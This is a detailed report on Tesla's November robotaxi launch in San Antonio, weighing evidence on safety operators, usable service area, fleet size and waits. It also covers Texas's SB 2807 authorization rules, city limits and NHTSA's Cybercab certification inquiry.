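Electrek (2026) wrote in April that Waymo ran in Dallas and Houston with no monitors, no chase cars and no need for remote supervision. The claim about remote supervision is true only if supervision means constant watching. Waymo's cars do send requests for help to people, and Waymo, like the other six companies, refused to tell Markey how often.

A remote worker can also make things worse. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software had the final decision and accepted the wrong answer. Markey's staff ask whether a slow connection or the lack of a US license played a part, but have no evidence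 that either did. The case shows that letting the car reject advice isn't a complete safeguard, especially when the car asks for help because it can't interpret the scene itself.

### The evidence from San Antonio

Tesla wrote its letter to Markey more than seven months before the San Antonio service began. At that time Tesla had remote staff only in Austin and Palo Alto, and described the Palo Alto group as a backup for Austin. The same offices may now cover San Antonio, but Tesla could have expanded them or changed the rules since.

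Tesla's more general descriptions don't make clear whether an employee sits in the front of the car. Tesla told Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025", but a monitor rode with the passengers for the first seven months. In its rider guide, Tesla promises a "driverless experience" and says riders can always ask the car to pull over or stop, which would be possible with or without an employee aboard.

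Launch-day reports from DoNews, Schock and the Chinese financial site 金融界 use the more specific word "unsupervised" for San Antonio. 金融界's *特斯拉Robotaxi服务拓展至圣安东尼奥，服务区域约275平方英里* (2026) also describes the Fort Worth service, which it dates to 2 November, as unsupervised. The site states that AI generated the text from third-party data. All three reports probably go back to Tesla's post on X and a handful of articles about it, so they count for less than three independent reports would. Schock noted that he had found no second independent source for the launch itself.

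None of the three cites a rider or a video from a San Antonio car. The zero on Robotaxi Tracker that morning doesn't show whether the cars had operators either, because its volunteers had logged no Teslas there at all.

Even a Tesla video of an empty car would not prove that the cars carrying passengers have no monitors, because the company can choose which car to film. When Tesla opened the service in Dallas and Houston in April, it posted footage of cars driving through both cities with nobody inside, but Dallas Innovates reported that it was unclear whether the cars carrying passengers would have monitors.

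Tesla's operations elsewhere provide better evidence. By November it had apparently removed the monitors from its whole Austin fleet, and it had opened Miami without them. It was also carrying passengers in Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel for an operator to use. San Antonio is about 80 miles from Austin and under the same state rules, and its cars presumably run the same software. It would be strange for Tesla to put monitors back into all the San Antonio cars unless it had found a problem.

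Most of the San Antonio cars probably had no safety operator on opening day. This is an inference from Tesla's habits, which have changed before, as they did in Austin in February. Tesla may also have wanted a few weeks of rides with monitors on streets where its cars had never carried passengers.

It is harder to guess whether chase cars followed the robotaxis. Tesla seems to have used chase cars when it first removed the monitors in Austin, and the first days in a new city would be a natural time to use them again. A service described as "unsupervised" could still have chase cars, or a team in Austin watching every trip on a screen, which would be practical with only a handful of cars.

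A clear video from a passenger would prove that one car had empty front seats on one trip. To estimate the share of the whole fleet running that way, observers would need to log many sightings over several weeks, noting the license plate and who, if anyone, was in front. Tesla watchers used roughly this method to work out the Austin figures in March.

### Why the answer matters

A smooth ride with a safety operator is weak evidence that the car would be safe without one. If, for illustration, operators prevent nine out of ten crashes the software would otherwise cause, a fleet that crashes once every 500,000 miles with operators would crash once every 50,000 miles without them. Outsiders don't know the real proportion. Tesla can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done next, but passengers can only see that the trip ended safely.

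Passengers' impressions are weak evidence of safety, even when the front seats are empty. If the software needed one critical intervention every 50,000 miles and the average trip were seven miles, a rider would encounter such a situation about once in 7,000 trips. Both very good software and software far too dangerous to run without a driver would probably produce a few dozen smooth rides on YouTube.

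The same problem affects crash statistics. If Tesla combines miles driven with and without operators, its crash rate could change because the software improved or only because the share of miles with an operator changed. To compare months or cities, a reader needs to know how many miles were driven with an operator and how many without.

Whether an operator is in the car also affects who gets blamed for a crash. If an employee is sitting beside a stop switch, people will ask why that employee didn't use it. Otherwise, they will focus on Tesla's software and the company's decision to send the car out without an operator.

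If a monitor earns $20 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour, the wage adds $10 to the cost of each ride. A remote worker on the same wage who covers 43 cars, as at Waymo, adds less than 25 cents. The $20 is only a round number, and these figures leave out cleaning, charging and fetching broken cars, but they show why Tesla can't run a cheap taxi service with monitors aboard. We therefore can't infer much about the economics from a low fare in San Antonio unless we know whether the car has a monitor.

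### Reasons for keeping quiet

Tesla told Markey that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets. Nuro, another of the seven companies, argued that publishing details of its operations could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. Both concerns are reasonable for some of the information Markey requested, such as how the connection between car and office works. An attacker who broke into that connection might be able to unlock a car's doors.

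Companies also have a reasonable case for not publishing how often remote staff step in. A car that requests help in every uncertain situation may be safer than one that seldom does, yet it would look worse in a ranking. And a company still deciding which cars need operators may not want to announce an arrangement it could change the following week.

A less flattering possible reason is that Tesla benefits from being vague. Electrek points out that Tesla sells its stock on the promise of a huge robotaxi network. Disclosing that half the cars in a new city carried monitors would spoil the announcement. There is no evidence that this is why Tesla was silent in San Antonio, but the company has been quick to publicize empty front seats, as Musk did in January, and was much quieter when the monitors came back.

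Markey's staff reply that the public deserves to know how much these cars depend on people. They consider Tesla's refusal especially concerning because its remote workers can drive the cars. When his office released the report on 31 March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the delay on the connection, and would require companies to report on all three. In June, Markey and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, complained to the regulator that self-driving companies have to report little safety data (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

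The critics have the better case on most of this. Publishing a monthly total of help requests, along with the miles driven and the main reasons for the requests, would give an attacker nothing useful. It would also help readers see whether the cars request help as a precaution or because they can't proceed without it. Secrecy about safety operators can't protect much, because anyone on a San Antonio sidewalk can see whether the front seats are empty.

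## Where the cars go and how long riders wait

Tesla's San Antonio service area runs from Loop 1604, the outer ring road, on the north side of the city to just south of downtown, leaving out most of the South Side. Robotaxi Tracker lists the area as 274 square miles. 金融界 gives 275, presumably from rounding the same map differently.

About one million people live inside Tesla's service area, according to Schock, who puts that at 51% of the metropolitan region. That share fits the Census Bureau's urban area, the continuously built-up part of the region, which had about 2 million people in 2020. The official metropolitan area has around 2.7 million residents, so the share there would be closer to 37%.

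San Antonio's service area was the largest Tesla had launched with in any city, and it matched the area Austin had after sixteen months. Austin began with about 20 square miles in June 2025 and took most of a year to reach 245, according to Electrek. Dallas and Houston each started with about 25 square miles in April 2026. Waymo's zone in San Antonio covers about 59 square miles, though its cars do go to the airport.

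Tesla can enlarge the service area on its map without adding cars. Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* described one earlier expansion as "essentially drawing a bigger box on a map". The usefulness of the San Antonio service depends on which addresses the app accepts and how many cars are operating, neither of which the map outline shows.

Tesla reportedly does not plan to serve the airport. Leaving it out shrinks the zone by less than 2%, but the airport handles roughly 11 million passengers a year, many of whom need a ride to or from a place inside Tesla's map.

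### Which addresses the app accepts

When a rider drops a pin on the map, the app checks that exact spot and may reject it even if it is well inside the published outline. The usable area is the part of the map where the app accepts a pickup or drop-off.

Koby Pierce, a Tesla fan, measured the usable area in four Texas cities, and the website Not a Tesla App published his results four days before the San Antonio launch. According to Schock, Pierce ran the app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and tested where the app would allow a ride. An emulator lets its user set the phone's location, so one person can test places across Texas without traveling.

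To turn such tests into an area, a tester can spread points evenly over the outline, work out the share the app accepts and multiply that by the size of the map. Pierce's results were:

| City | Usable share of the published map |
|---|---|
| Austin | 59% (160 of 273 square miles) |
| Fort Worth | 73% |
| Houston | 74% |
| Dallas | 78% |

The precision of these figures depends on how many points Pierce tried, which Schock doesn't report. With 400 random points in a city, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Chance could then easily explain the differences among Fort Worth, Houston and Dallas, but not Austin's much lower figure.

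The app often rejects airports, railroad crossings, parks and thinly populated land. Few people live in those places, so the service reaches a larger share of residents than of land. In Austin, the usable 59% of the map contains 83% of the residents, so the accepted parts are more than three times as densely populated as the rejected parts.

The share of land overstates the problem for riders, since nobody needs a taxi from a railroad crossing, and a rider whose pin the app rejects may only have to walk across the street. The share of residents understates it, because it counts people only where they live and so misses places like airport terminals and office towers.

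A trip also needs a usable address at both ends, so gaps in the service area can rule out a larger share of trips than of addresses. If 83% of Austin's residents live at a usable address, and one resident picked at random wants to visit another, the chance that the app accepts both addresses is 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69%. The true figure may be higher, because real trips aren't random and neighboring addresses probably tend to be usable or unusable together.

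If San Antonio resembles the other four cities, 59% to 78% of its 274-square-mile map is usable, or about 162 to 214 square miles. Schock cites Electrek's estimate of 160 to 210 square miles. Both ranges are inferred from other cities. Schock found no independent test of the San Antonio map on launch day, and nobody seems to have published one since.

I think the higher end of that range is more likely than Austin's 59% would suggest, but only if most of the mapped area is built up. The land between downtown and Loop 1604 is largely built up.

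Robotaxis can't enter some of the area, whatever Tesla does. Fort Sam Houston, an Army post just northeast of downtown, checks identification at its gates, and the cars have nobody in the front seats to show it.

### The hole in downtown Houston

In April, Tesla's Houston zone covered suburbs nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, including Jersey Village and Willowbrook, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). On 26 October, Tesla extended the zone into a long, rocket-shaped corridor reaching downtown and the suburb of Bellaire.

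Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and had worked at Tesla that summer, went to Houston to try Tesla's robotaxi service. *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) describes a video he posted of the app. When McKanna placed a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published outline, the app showed that the location was not available. For a different, two-block trip, the app quoted about 40 minutes in the car. Even at 15 miles an hour, a car covers 10 miles in that time, so the planned route was probably very indirect.

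McKanna said robotaxi companies' maps are often "kind of fake" in this way, since no operator serves every street inside its outline. But he called Houston by far the worst he had seen.

In Pierce's tests, though, Houston did better than Austin, with 74% of its map usable. Pierce may have tested the city before the map grew. Both men could also be right. Downtown Houston is only a few square miles, so an app could reject much of it and still accept three quarters of the map. Those few square miles may matter more to someone going to work than the rest of the map does.

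This is a reason to be careful with the San Antonio estimate. Even if 200 square miles turn out to be usable, riders need to know whether that area includes the River Walk, the Alamo and the downtown hotels. A tester could find out in a few minutes by trying perhaps twenty popular destinations, which would be more informative than another percentage.

The rocket shape may also help explain why the Houston map fits the service so badly. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) compares the rocket with a phallic outline that Tesla gave its Austin map in 2025. If Tesla chooses an outline partly for its shape, it will include some land to complete that shape. San Antonio's outline, by contrast, seems to follow the city's geography.

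### Counting the cars

The count of zero on launch morning may reflect a delay in listing cars. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, a volunteer who spots a new car must sign in, enter its license plate and upload at least one photo, and an administrator reviews the submission before the car is added. A car could therefore have carried passengers at 5 a.m. and still been waiting for approval at 9.

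The service was still running on 19 November, when Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed San Antonio among the cities where Tesla was serving riders. It is still unclear how many cars Tesla has there.

Tesla's earlier launches suggest that it started in San Antonio with a small number of cars. Axios reported two cars in Houston in the opening days. By early June, about seven weeks after launch, Robotaxi Tracker's data showed three active cars in Dallas and six in Houston, according to Electrek. Houston's fleet had grown to 34 by October. Tesla had far more cars available in November than in April, so San Antonio may well have started with more than two, but a fleet of several hundred would not fit the pattern of earlier launches.

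Robotaxi Tracker publishes several figures that are easy to confuse. Its Tesla total includes every robotaxi volunteers have ever found, even if it no longer carries passengers, while its active count includes only cars with recent activity. The site also separates cars that carry the public from test cars. The Tesla total was 666 on the morning of the San Antonio launch, according to Schock.

In a new city with few enthusiasts, a weekly count by volunteers could miss most of the fleet. If a robotaxi gives 15 rides a day, or 105 a week, and one rider in 100 reports the car, the chance that nobody reports it in a given week is 0.99^105, or about 35%. If only one rider in 500 reports it, the chance rises to about 81%.

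Texas provides a check on the volunteers. Since May 2026 the state has published how many automated vehicles each company has listed with it, and Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a story from Bloomberg, gives Tesla's number in early June as 59. The main counts since April are:

| Date (2026) | Number of Teslas | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
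| April | More than 40 | Robotaxis in Austin, about a dozen of them without an operator |
| Early June | 29 | Active cars that volunteers had found in Austin (20), Houston (6) and Dallas (3); the Austin figure leaves out cars with operators |
| 9 June | 59 | Tesla's whole fleet in Texas, from state data |
| Early September | 420 | Tesla's vehicles on the Texas list, including 45 Cybercabs |
| 22 September | 8 | Cars active in Austin over the previous seven days |
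| 26 October | 34 | Cars in Houston |
| 9 November | 666 | Every Tesla robotaxi on Robotaxi Tracker |
| Late November | 1,107 | Cybercabs on the Texas list |

In the September rows, Texas had 420 Teslas on its list at the start of the month, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, reported only eight active in Austin three weeks later. Volunteers surely missed some active cars, and some of the 420 worked in Dallas or Houston. That can hardly explain the whole difference, so Tesla had probably listed many cars that it wasn't using for rides.

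A car's entry on the Texas list shows that Tesla has told the state about the car, but not that it has carried any riders. Platform Aeronaut's *Methodology*, from a website that copies the list and records changes to it, describes each entry as a vehicle identification number with a model year, make and model. Entries don't include the city where a car operates, so the list can't show how many are in San Antonio. According to the site, the date it first detects a new car isn't necessarily the date the car entered service.

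*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the list grew by 285 Cybercabs on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day. This jump is also more likely to reflect an upload of paperwork than 285 cars starting work that day. Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs. As of 19 November, Tesla was using Cybercabs only in Austin and Dallas, not yet in San Antonio.

Even allowing for all this, Tesla's fleet has clearly grown a great deal since June, but it is still behind Musk's schedule. He had predicted at least 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, and Electrek counted about 42.

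### From cars to minutes

We can estimate how long a San Antonio rider would wait from the size of the map and the number of free cars. If the cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is about half the square root of the area per free car:

average distance ≈ ½ × √(area ÷ free cars)

With 20 free cars across 274 square miles, there is one car per 13.7 square miles. The nearest car is on average half the square root of that area away, or 1.85 miles. Roads rarely run straight to the rider, so a common adjustment is to multiply the distance by 1.3, which makes the drive 2.4 miles. At 20 miles an hour, that takes about 7 minutes.

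With four free cars, the same calculation gives an average wait of about 16 minutes. One rider in ten would wait about 28 minutes or longer, compared with about 12 minutes or longer with 20 cars.

The average wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of free cars, so Tesla needs four times as many to cut it in half. A 5-minute average across the whole map would take about 42 free cars. If only 162 to 214 square miles are usable, 25 to 33 would be enough, provided the cars stay in that area. An app that rejects remote addresses therefore shortens the wait for riders elsewhere.

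The formula leaves out several factors that affect waits. Tesla can shorten waits by sending idle cars to places where it expects requests. Riders near the edge of the zone wait longer, especially when there are very few cars, because they have cars on only one side. Traffic at 5 p.m. may be slower than 20 miles an hour.

The most important detail is the word "free". A fleet of 20 has 20 free cars only when nobody is riding. Suppose that the average trip is 7 miles, which takes 21 minutes at the same speed, and that getting in and out takes another 2. A car is then busy for 23 minutes plus the time it spends driving to the rider. For a fleet of 20, this gives:

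| Free cars | Cars busy | Average drive to the rider | Rides completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 minutes | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 minutes | 25 |
| 1 | 19 | 32 minutes | 21 |

Twenty cars on this map, which covers a million residents, can complete at most about 25 rides an hour. If Tesla accepts more requests than that, the fleet carries fewer people because the cars spend more time driving empty across the city. With a fleet this small, turning riders away at busy times is the right policy, though it may frustrate them.

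The same formula gives a rough idea of the best waits other Texas cities could have had, if every car that observers counted had been free:

| City and month (2026) | Map, in square miles | Cars counted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, April | 244 | 40 | 5 minutes |
| Houston, April | 24 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| Austin, June | About 273 | 20 | 7 minutes |
| Austin, September | About 273 | 8 | 11 minutes |

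The map size for June and September is the one Pierce used in November. The June figure also leaves out cars with operators, so riders who could get one may have waited less.

Houston's two cars could in theory reach a rider as quickly as 20 cars in San Antonio, because Houston's service area was so small. But a flat tire on one car would cut the service in half. Even with both cars running, if each is busy half the time, both are busy about a quarter of the time, and anyone who requests a ride then has to wait for a trip to end.

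### Waits in practice

Actual waits have often been longer than these minimums. In June, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) listed a very limited fleet and long wait times among the service's problems in Austin, and noted that a larger service area could make both worse. CleanTechnica is generally friendly to electric cars, and credited Tesla in the same article with "inching forward". The Bloomberg story eight days later put long waits and stalled rides in its headline.

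Robotaxi Tracker also measures waits automatically, with software that checks Tesla's service from fixed points around a city and records the estimated wait at each one. As of April 2026, it did this only in Austin and the Bay Area. McKanna (2026) reported in *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Feb 20, 2026)* that the Austin service had been available less often than a week earlier, with slightly longer waits, while the Bay Area was roughly steady.

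These averages make the service look better than it is, because Robotaxi Tracker marks the times when the app reports high demand or no service as unavailable and leaves them out. If the app quoted a 10-minute wait half the time and offered no ride the other half, the average wait would still be 10 minutes. Comparing cities therefore requires both the average wait and the availability percentage.

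Robotaxi Tracker also uses quoted waits to estimate how many cars are active. Its software converts each wait into the distance a car could cover in that time, then looks for the fewest cars that could explain all the quotes at once. For example, if two points on opposite sides of Austin both show a 3-minute wait, there must be a different car near each. This is a sensible way to estimate the minimum number of active cars, as long as Tesla's quotes are accurate.

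The site's estimate of idle cars is much less reliable. The site scores the shortest wait and the average wait, combines the scores with weights of 70% and 30%, and multiplies the result by 1.5 and by the square root of the number of points that have service. In its example, 12 points with a shortest wait of 2 minutes and an average of 5 produce an estimate of four idle cars. With 12 points, the formula can never give more than five, however many cars are idle. The distance formula implies that a 5-minute average across the whole Austin map would take about 40 free cars. The two estimates could agree only if the points were clustered in a small part of the city.

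On a map as large as San Antonio's, the route affects total travel time at least as much as the wait does. Downtown is about 13 miles from the northern part of Loop 1604 in a straight line, or perhaps 17 by road. Driving that distance takes about 50 minutes on surface streets at 20 miles an hour and less than 20 minutes on an open highway at 60. It is unclear whether Tesla's San Antonio cars use highways. Lambert reported that Austin's Cybercabs were still avoiding them in September.

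### Hours and fares

Neither Schock nor 金融界 gives a closing time for the San Antonio service, which starts at 5 a.m. It probably closes at 10 p.m., as in most of Tesla's cities, or at 11 p.m., as in Austin. Heavy rain may interrupt the service.

Austin's hours used to be longer. Robotaxi Tracker's notes show that the service there at one time closed only from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., then began running 24 hours a day on 11 December 2025. Every passenger ride in Austin still had a monitor at that point. Tesla probably shortened the hours as it removed the monitors, which would fit Musk's remarks about gray kittens and dark roads. The shorter hours are a considerable loss for riders, because many Texas bars stay open until 2 a.m., and the people leaving them are among those who most need someone else to drive.

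Neither of the two San Antonio launch reports mentions a fare, and Tesla gave no prices when it announced service in Dallas and Houston in April. The first riders in Austin paid a flat $4.20 in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That fare is a poor guide to current fares in San Antonio, since Tesla set it for a small group of invited riders in a much smaller service area.

A fare as low as $4.20 would also make waits longer, because Tesla would have to limit demand for its small fleet by letting people wait rather than by charging more. If 20 cars together gave 25 rides an hour for 17 hours a day, they would take in about $1,800 a day at that fare, or $90 per car, before Tesla paid for electricity, cleaning or remote staff.

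## Who gives permission to operate in Texas

Texas authorizes robotaxi companies for the whole state, so Tesla did not need San Antonio's permission to start its service there. Tesla had apparently held its state authorization since May. It also needs a ride-hailing license from a second state agency. The federal government sets safety standards for the cars but does not license taxi services.

### The 2017 law

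Before 2017, Texas had no laws specifically for self-driving cars. That year the legislature allowed them on public roads with or without a licensed driver inside. Owners did not have to apply for permission, but each car needed registration, insurance and a recording device, and it had to meet federal standards and be capable of obeying traffic laws.

The same law stopped cities from regulating the cars. Austin could no longer require companies to share data or to keep their cars out of particular areas, as Swiatecki (2023) reported in *Mobility Committee laments state law curtailing city's power over driverless car companies*. The law placed a similar ban on state agencies, so for eight years no public body in Texas could require a robotaxi company to get a permit for its driverless cars.

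Before Tesla's first launch, in Austin, the city could ask the company for information but had no power to require it. In May 2025, weeks before the launch, Austin officials still did not know which level of automation Tesla was testing. Mathews (2025) reported in *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* that the fire department had not received a guide to the cars. Tesla was talking to the city, and had driven one of its cars alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street.

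### Senate Bill 2807

In 2025 the legislature gave the state more control through Senate Bill 2807, which passed the Senate by 30 votes to 1 and the House by 96 to 42. A company that carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver must now have authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV).

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the agencies still had to write detailed rules. The last of these took effect on 27 February 2026, and authorization became mandatory 90 days later, on 28 May, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies could apply from 21 April, according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

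An applicant must state in writing that each car:

- can obey Texas traffic laws
- has a recording device, which TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) describes as one that lets people retrieve data after a collision
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including vehicle safety standards
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails
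- has a valid registration and title
- carries the liability insurance that the law requires for its type and use

The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for firefighters, police and ambulance crews. *S.B. No. 2807* requires the plan to explain how to reach a support worker who is available whenever the car is running, how to move and tow the car safely, and how to tell whether the software is driving.

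TxDMV must approve any application that meets these requirements. The law does not require a road test, a clean crash record or a minimum number of miles. Applicants pay no fee, and the authorization never expires. Authorization therefore shows that the company has made certain written promises, but not that state engineers have examined the cars and found them safe.

The trade site evmagz reports that Tesla Robotaxi LLC, the subsidiary that holds Tesla's permits, appeared in state records as an authorized operator on 28 May 2026. The fan site Tesla North also reports the authorization. Neither source is strong, but the state's list of Tesla's cars supports them, because a company can add cars to that list only after TxDMV approves its application. Parameter reports that the first filings listed 42 Teslas and 577 Waymos.

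Tesla did not have to apply again for San Antonio. It needed no authorization in January, when it first carried passengers in Austin without safety monitors, because the requirement took effect four months later.

### How the state can stop a service

Operating without an authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. TxDMV can suspend, cancel or restrict a company's authorization on safety grounds only if a car is unsafe and its operation "endangers the public", which the law defines as having caused or being likely to cause serious bodily injury. In Texas, serious bodily injury means death, a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or the long-term loss of use of part of the body.

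The procedure has several steps:

1. TxDMV sends the company its evidence and sets a reasonable period for fixing the problem.
2. If the company does not certify a fix in time, TxDMV issues a decision.
3. The company has 10 days to request a review, and TxDMV has another 10 days to complete it. The suspension takes effect only then.
4. The company can appeal to a separate state office. If that office does not hold a hearing within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

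Suspending a company over a dangerous car could therefore take up to 20 days after TxDMV's decision, on top of the time allowed for the fix. But TxDMV can immediately suspend a company that fails to keep its paperwork up to date.

Many of the nuisances robotaxis cause in a city, such as stalling in an intersection or blocking a driveway, would also rarely meet the injury threshold. The Waymo that floodwater carried into Salado Creek in April might have met it, even though the car was empty, because a passenger could have drowned. Waymo suspended passenger service on its own, more than a month before TxDMV's enforcement powers began.

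Anyone can report a dangerous robotaxi through a complaint system that TxDMV (2026) announced on 2 June. Police can still enforce traffic laws on the spot.

### The ride-hailing license

Senate Bill 2807 also treats a company that sells robotaxi rides through an app as a transportation network company, the Texas legal term for businesses such as Uber and Lyft. These companies need a license from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Tesla had one by 8 August 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025).

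That license was valid until 6 August 2026, according to *Tesla secures rideshare licence in Texas for robotaxi service* (Gullapalli, 2025). Tesla has probably renewed it, since after that date it kept selling rides in Texas and opened in Fort Worth and San Antonio, but no news report seems to confirm the renewal.

The law adapts the ride-hailing rules for robotaxis. A robotaxi does not need four doors, which helps Tesla's two-seat Cybercab. It must carry the same insurance as a ride-hailing driver, which is $1 million of liability cover per incident during a ride.

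### Safety operators and the legal driver

Senate Bill 2807 does not require a company to tell the state or the public whether a safety operator is aboard. A company authorized to run cars without a human driver can still put employees in some or all of them. Tesla therefore broke no disclosure rule in the law by not saying whether its San Antonio cars carry safety operators.

The state encourages self-driving companies to be open, but only as advice. In a welcome packet for these companies, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) writes that "Transparency is key to success for public-facing businesses".

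The law defines a "human driver" as a person in the car who controls all or part of the driving. An employee who takes the wheel clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat do, because they could stop the car but normally did nothing else. Remote workers don't qualify even while steering, because they aren't in the car.

When the software is driving, the law treats it as the operator. If a San Antonio police officer sees a Tesla robotaxi run a red light with the software engaged, the ticket goes to the company that holds the authorization, even if a safety operator is in the car. If the safety operator switches the software off and then runs a red light, the ordinary rules for human drivers apply.

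After a collision, the car or someone acting for it must carry out an ordinary driver's duties, such as stopping, exchanging details and getting help for anyone injured. A car can't do all of this alone, so Tesla's remote staff would probably have to call an ambulance and speak to the police. Tesla must also report certain crashes to the federal regulator.

The law doesn't specify who must compensate an injured person. The older wording, which FindLaw reproduces, made the owner of the driving system the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic laws. The new wording makes the software the operator for purposes "including" that one. Lawyers may argue over whether the change matters in a lawsuit. Software can't pay damages, so an injured person would presumably still sue Tesla.

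### What San Antonio can still do

San Antonio can't cap the number of robotaxis, charge for a permit or ban the cars from the River Walk area during Fiesta, the city's spring festival. Senate Bill 2807 lifted much of the ban on state regulation but kept the ban on city regulation.

The city has more influence at its airport, which it owns. Texas generally lets airports set conditions and fees for ride-hailing pickups. Waymo has served San Antonio's airport since October, when it opened the service to all riders, according to Schock. It is unclear whether Tesla asked for access and was still negotiating, or chose not to serve the airport.

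The city also controls how companies can use land. On 21 July its zoning commission voted 8 to 2 for a change that would allow a robotaxi parking and charging lot in Tobin Hill, just north of downtown. The San Antonio Report, a news site, called the site a possible foothold for Tesla. A city could use zoning to limit noise, traffic or lighting at such a lot. If it rejected one merely because the cars drive themselves, the company could argue that the city was using zoning to regulate robotaxis.

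In March, city spokesperson Brian Chasnoff told the Texas Tribune (2026) that police and firefighters had received training and quick-reference guidance on what to do when a car stops responding, how to contact the company and how to redirect cars away from an emergency. Chasnoff said Waymo met with both departments in late 2025 "to familiarize our first responders with its vehicles". He spoke eight months before Tesla's launch, and his statement doesn't show whether Tesla has held similar meetings.

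State law requires Tesla to give the state its emergency plan, but doesn't require it to train San Antonio's emergency crews. Firefighters may therefore know how to disable a Waymo but have only a document to rely on for a Tesla.

Axios reported in February that San Antonio has no public dashboard of robotaxi incidents, although the state transportation department's crash database includes autonomous vehicles. The city could start its own record from police reports and residents' complaints, since collecting information about its streets isn't regulation, but it couldn't force Tesla to contribute.

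Cities can get results by talking with companies, even without legal power to compel them. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin in March, the company changed the areas its cars avoid during major events. Waymo said the changes matched or went beyond the city's request, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. But Waymo had not accepted an Austin fire battalion chief's offer to stage training exercises with hoses and hand signals, according to the same report.

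### Federal standards for the cars

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that its car complies. NHTSA doesn't approve each model before sale but can investigate afterward, according to the agency.

Tesla already certifies the Model Y as an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, and no federal standard yet tests how well software drives. Tesla could therefore use the car as a robotaxi in San Antonio without new federal approval.

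The Cybercab is much harder to certify, because many of the standards assume a human driver. Tesla certified that the car complies anyway. On 3 September, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 of the cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining whether Tesla based its certification on a decision that some standards don't apply to the car.

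A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. One concerns the rule in standard 135 that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Others concern mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the entire response confidential.

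Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). An exemption would also limit production. NHTSA exempted Amazon's Zoox car, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, from parts of eight standards. Zoox can deploy only 2,500 of these cars over two years, according to Funk's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla already had 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list in late November, and Musk wants to build millions.

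Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) argued that details of the Zoox decision should make Tesla more confident about skipping an exemption. But Tesla's case looks weak on the brake pedal. NHTSA included standard 135 in Zoox's exemption, which would have been unnecessary if the standard didn't apply to cars without drivers. Popa (2026) reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* that the government also proposed in June to drop the pedal requirement for cars built only to drive themselves, which it would have little reason to do if the requirement didn't already apply to them.

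The rules may change before the investigation ends. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said recently that the final rules should come soon, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). New rules would make future Cybercabs easier to certify, but wouldn't automatically settle whether the cars Tesla has already built complied with the old ones.

Texas exempts cars designed to drive themselves on every trip from its own equipment rules for human drivers, according to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*. But Tesla must still certify to TxDMV that its driving system meets federal law. If NHTSA rejected the Cybercab's certification, that could also cast doubt on Tesla's statement to TxDMV, though it would not affect San Antonio's Model Ys.

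NHTSA can also investigate safety defects in cars that meet every standard. On 9 October it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA must now decide whether to open a full investigation.

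If the agency finds a defect, it can order a recall, though companies usually start one themselves. Waymo recalled several thousand cars in December 2025 after some drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta (KPBS, 2025). A robotaxi company can often carry out a recall by updating the software in cars it already controls, which can be much quicker than having customers bring their cars to a repair shop.

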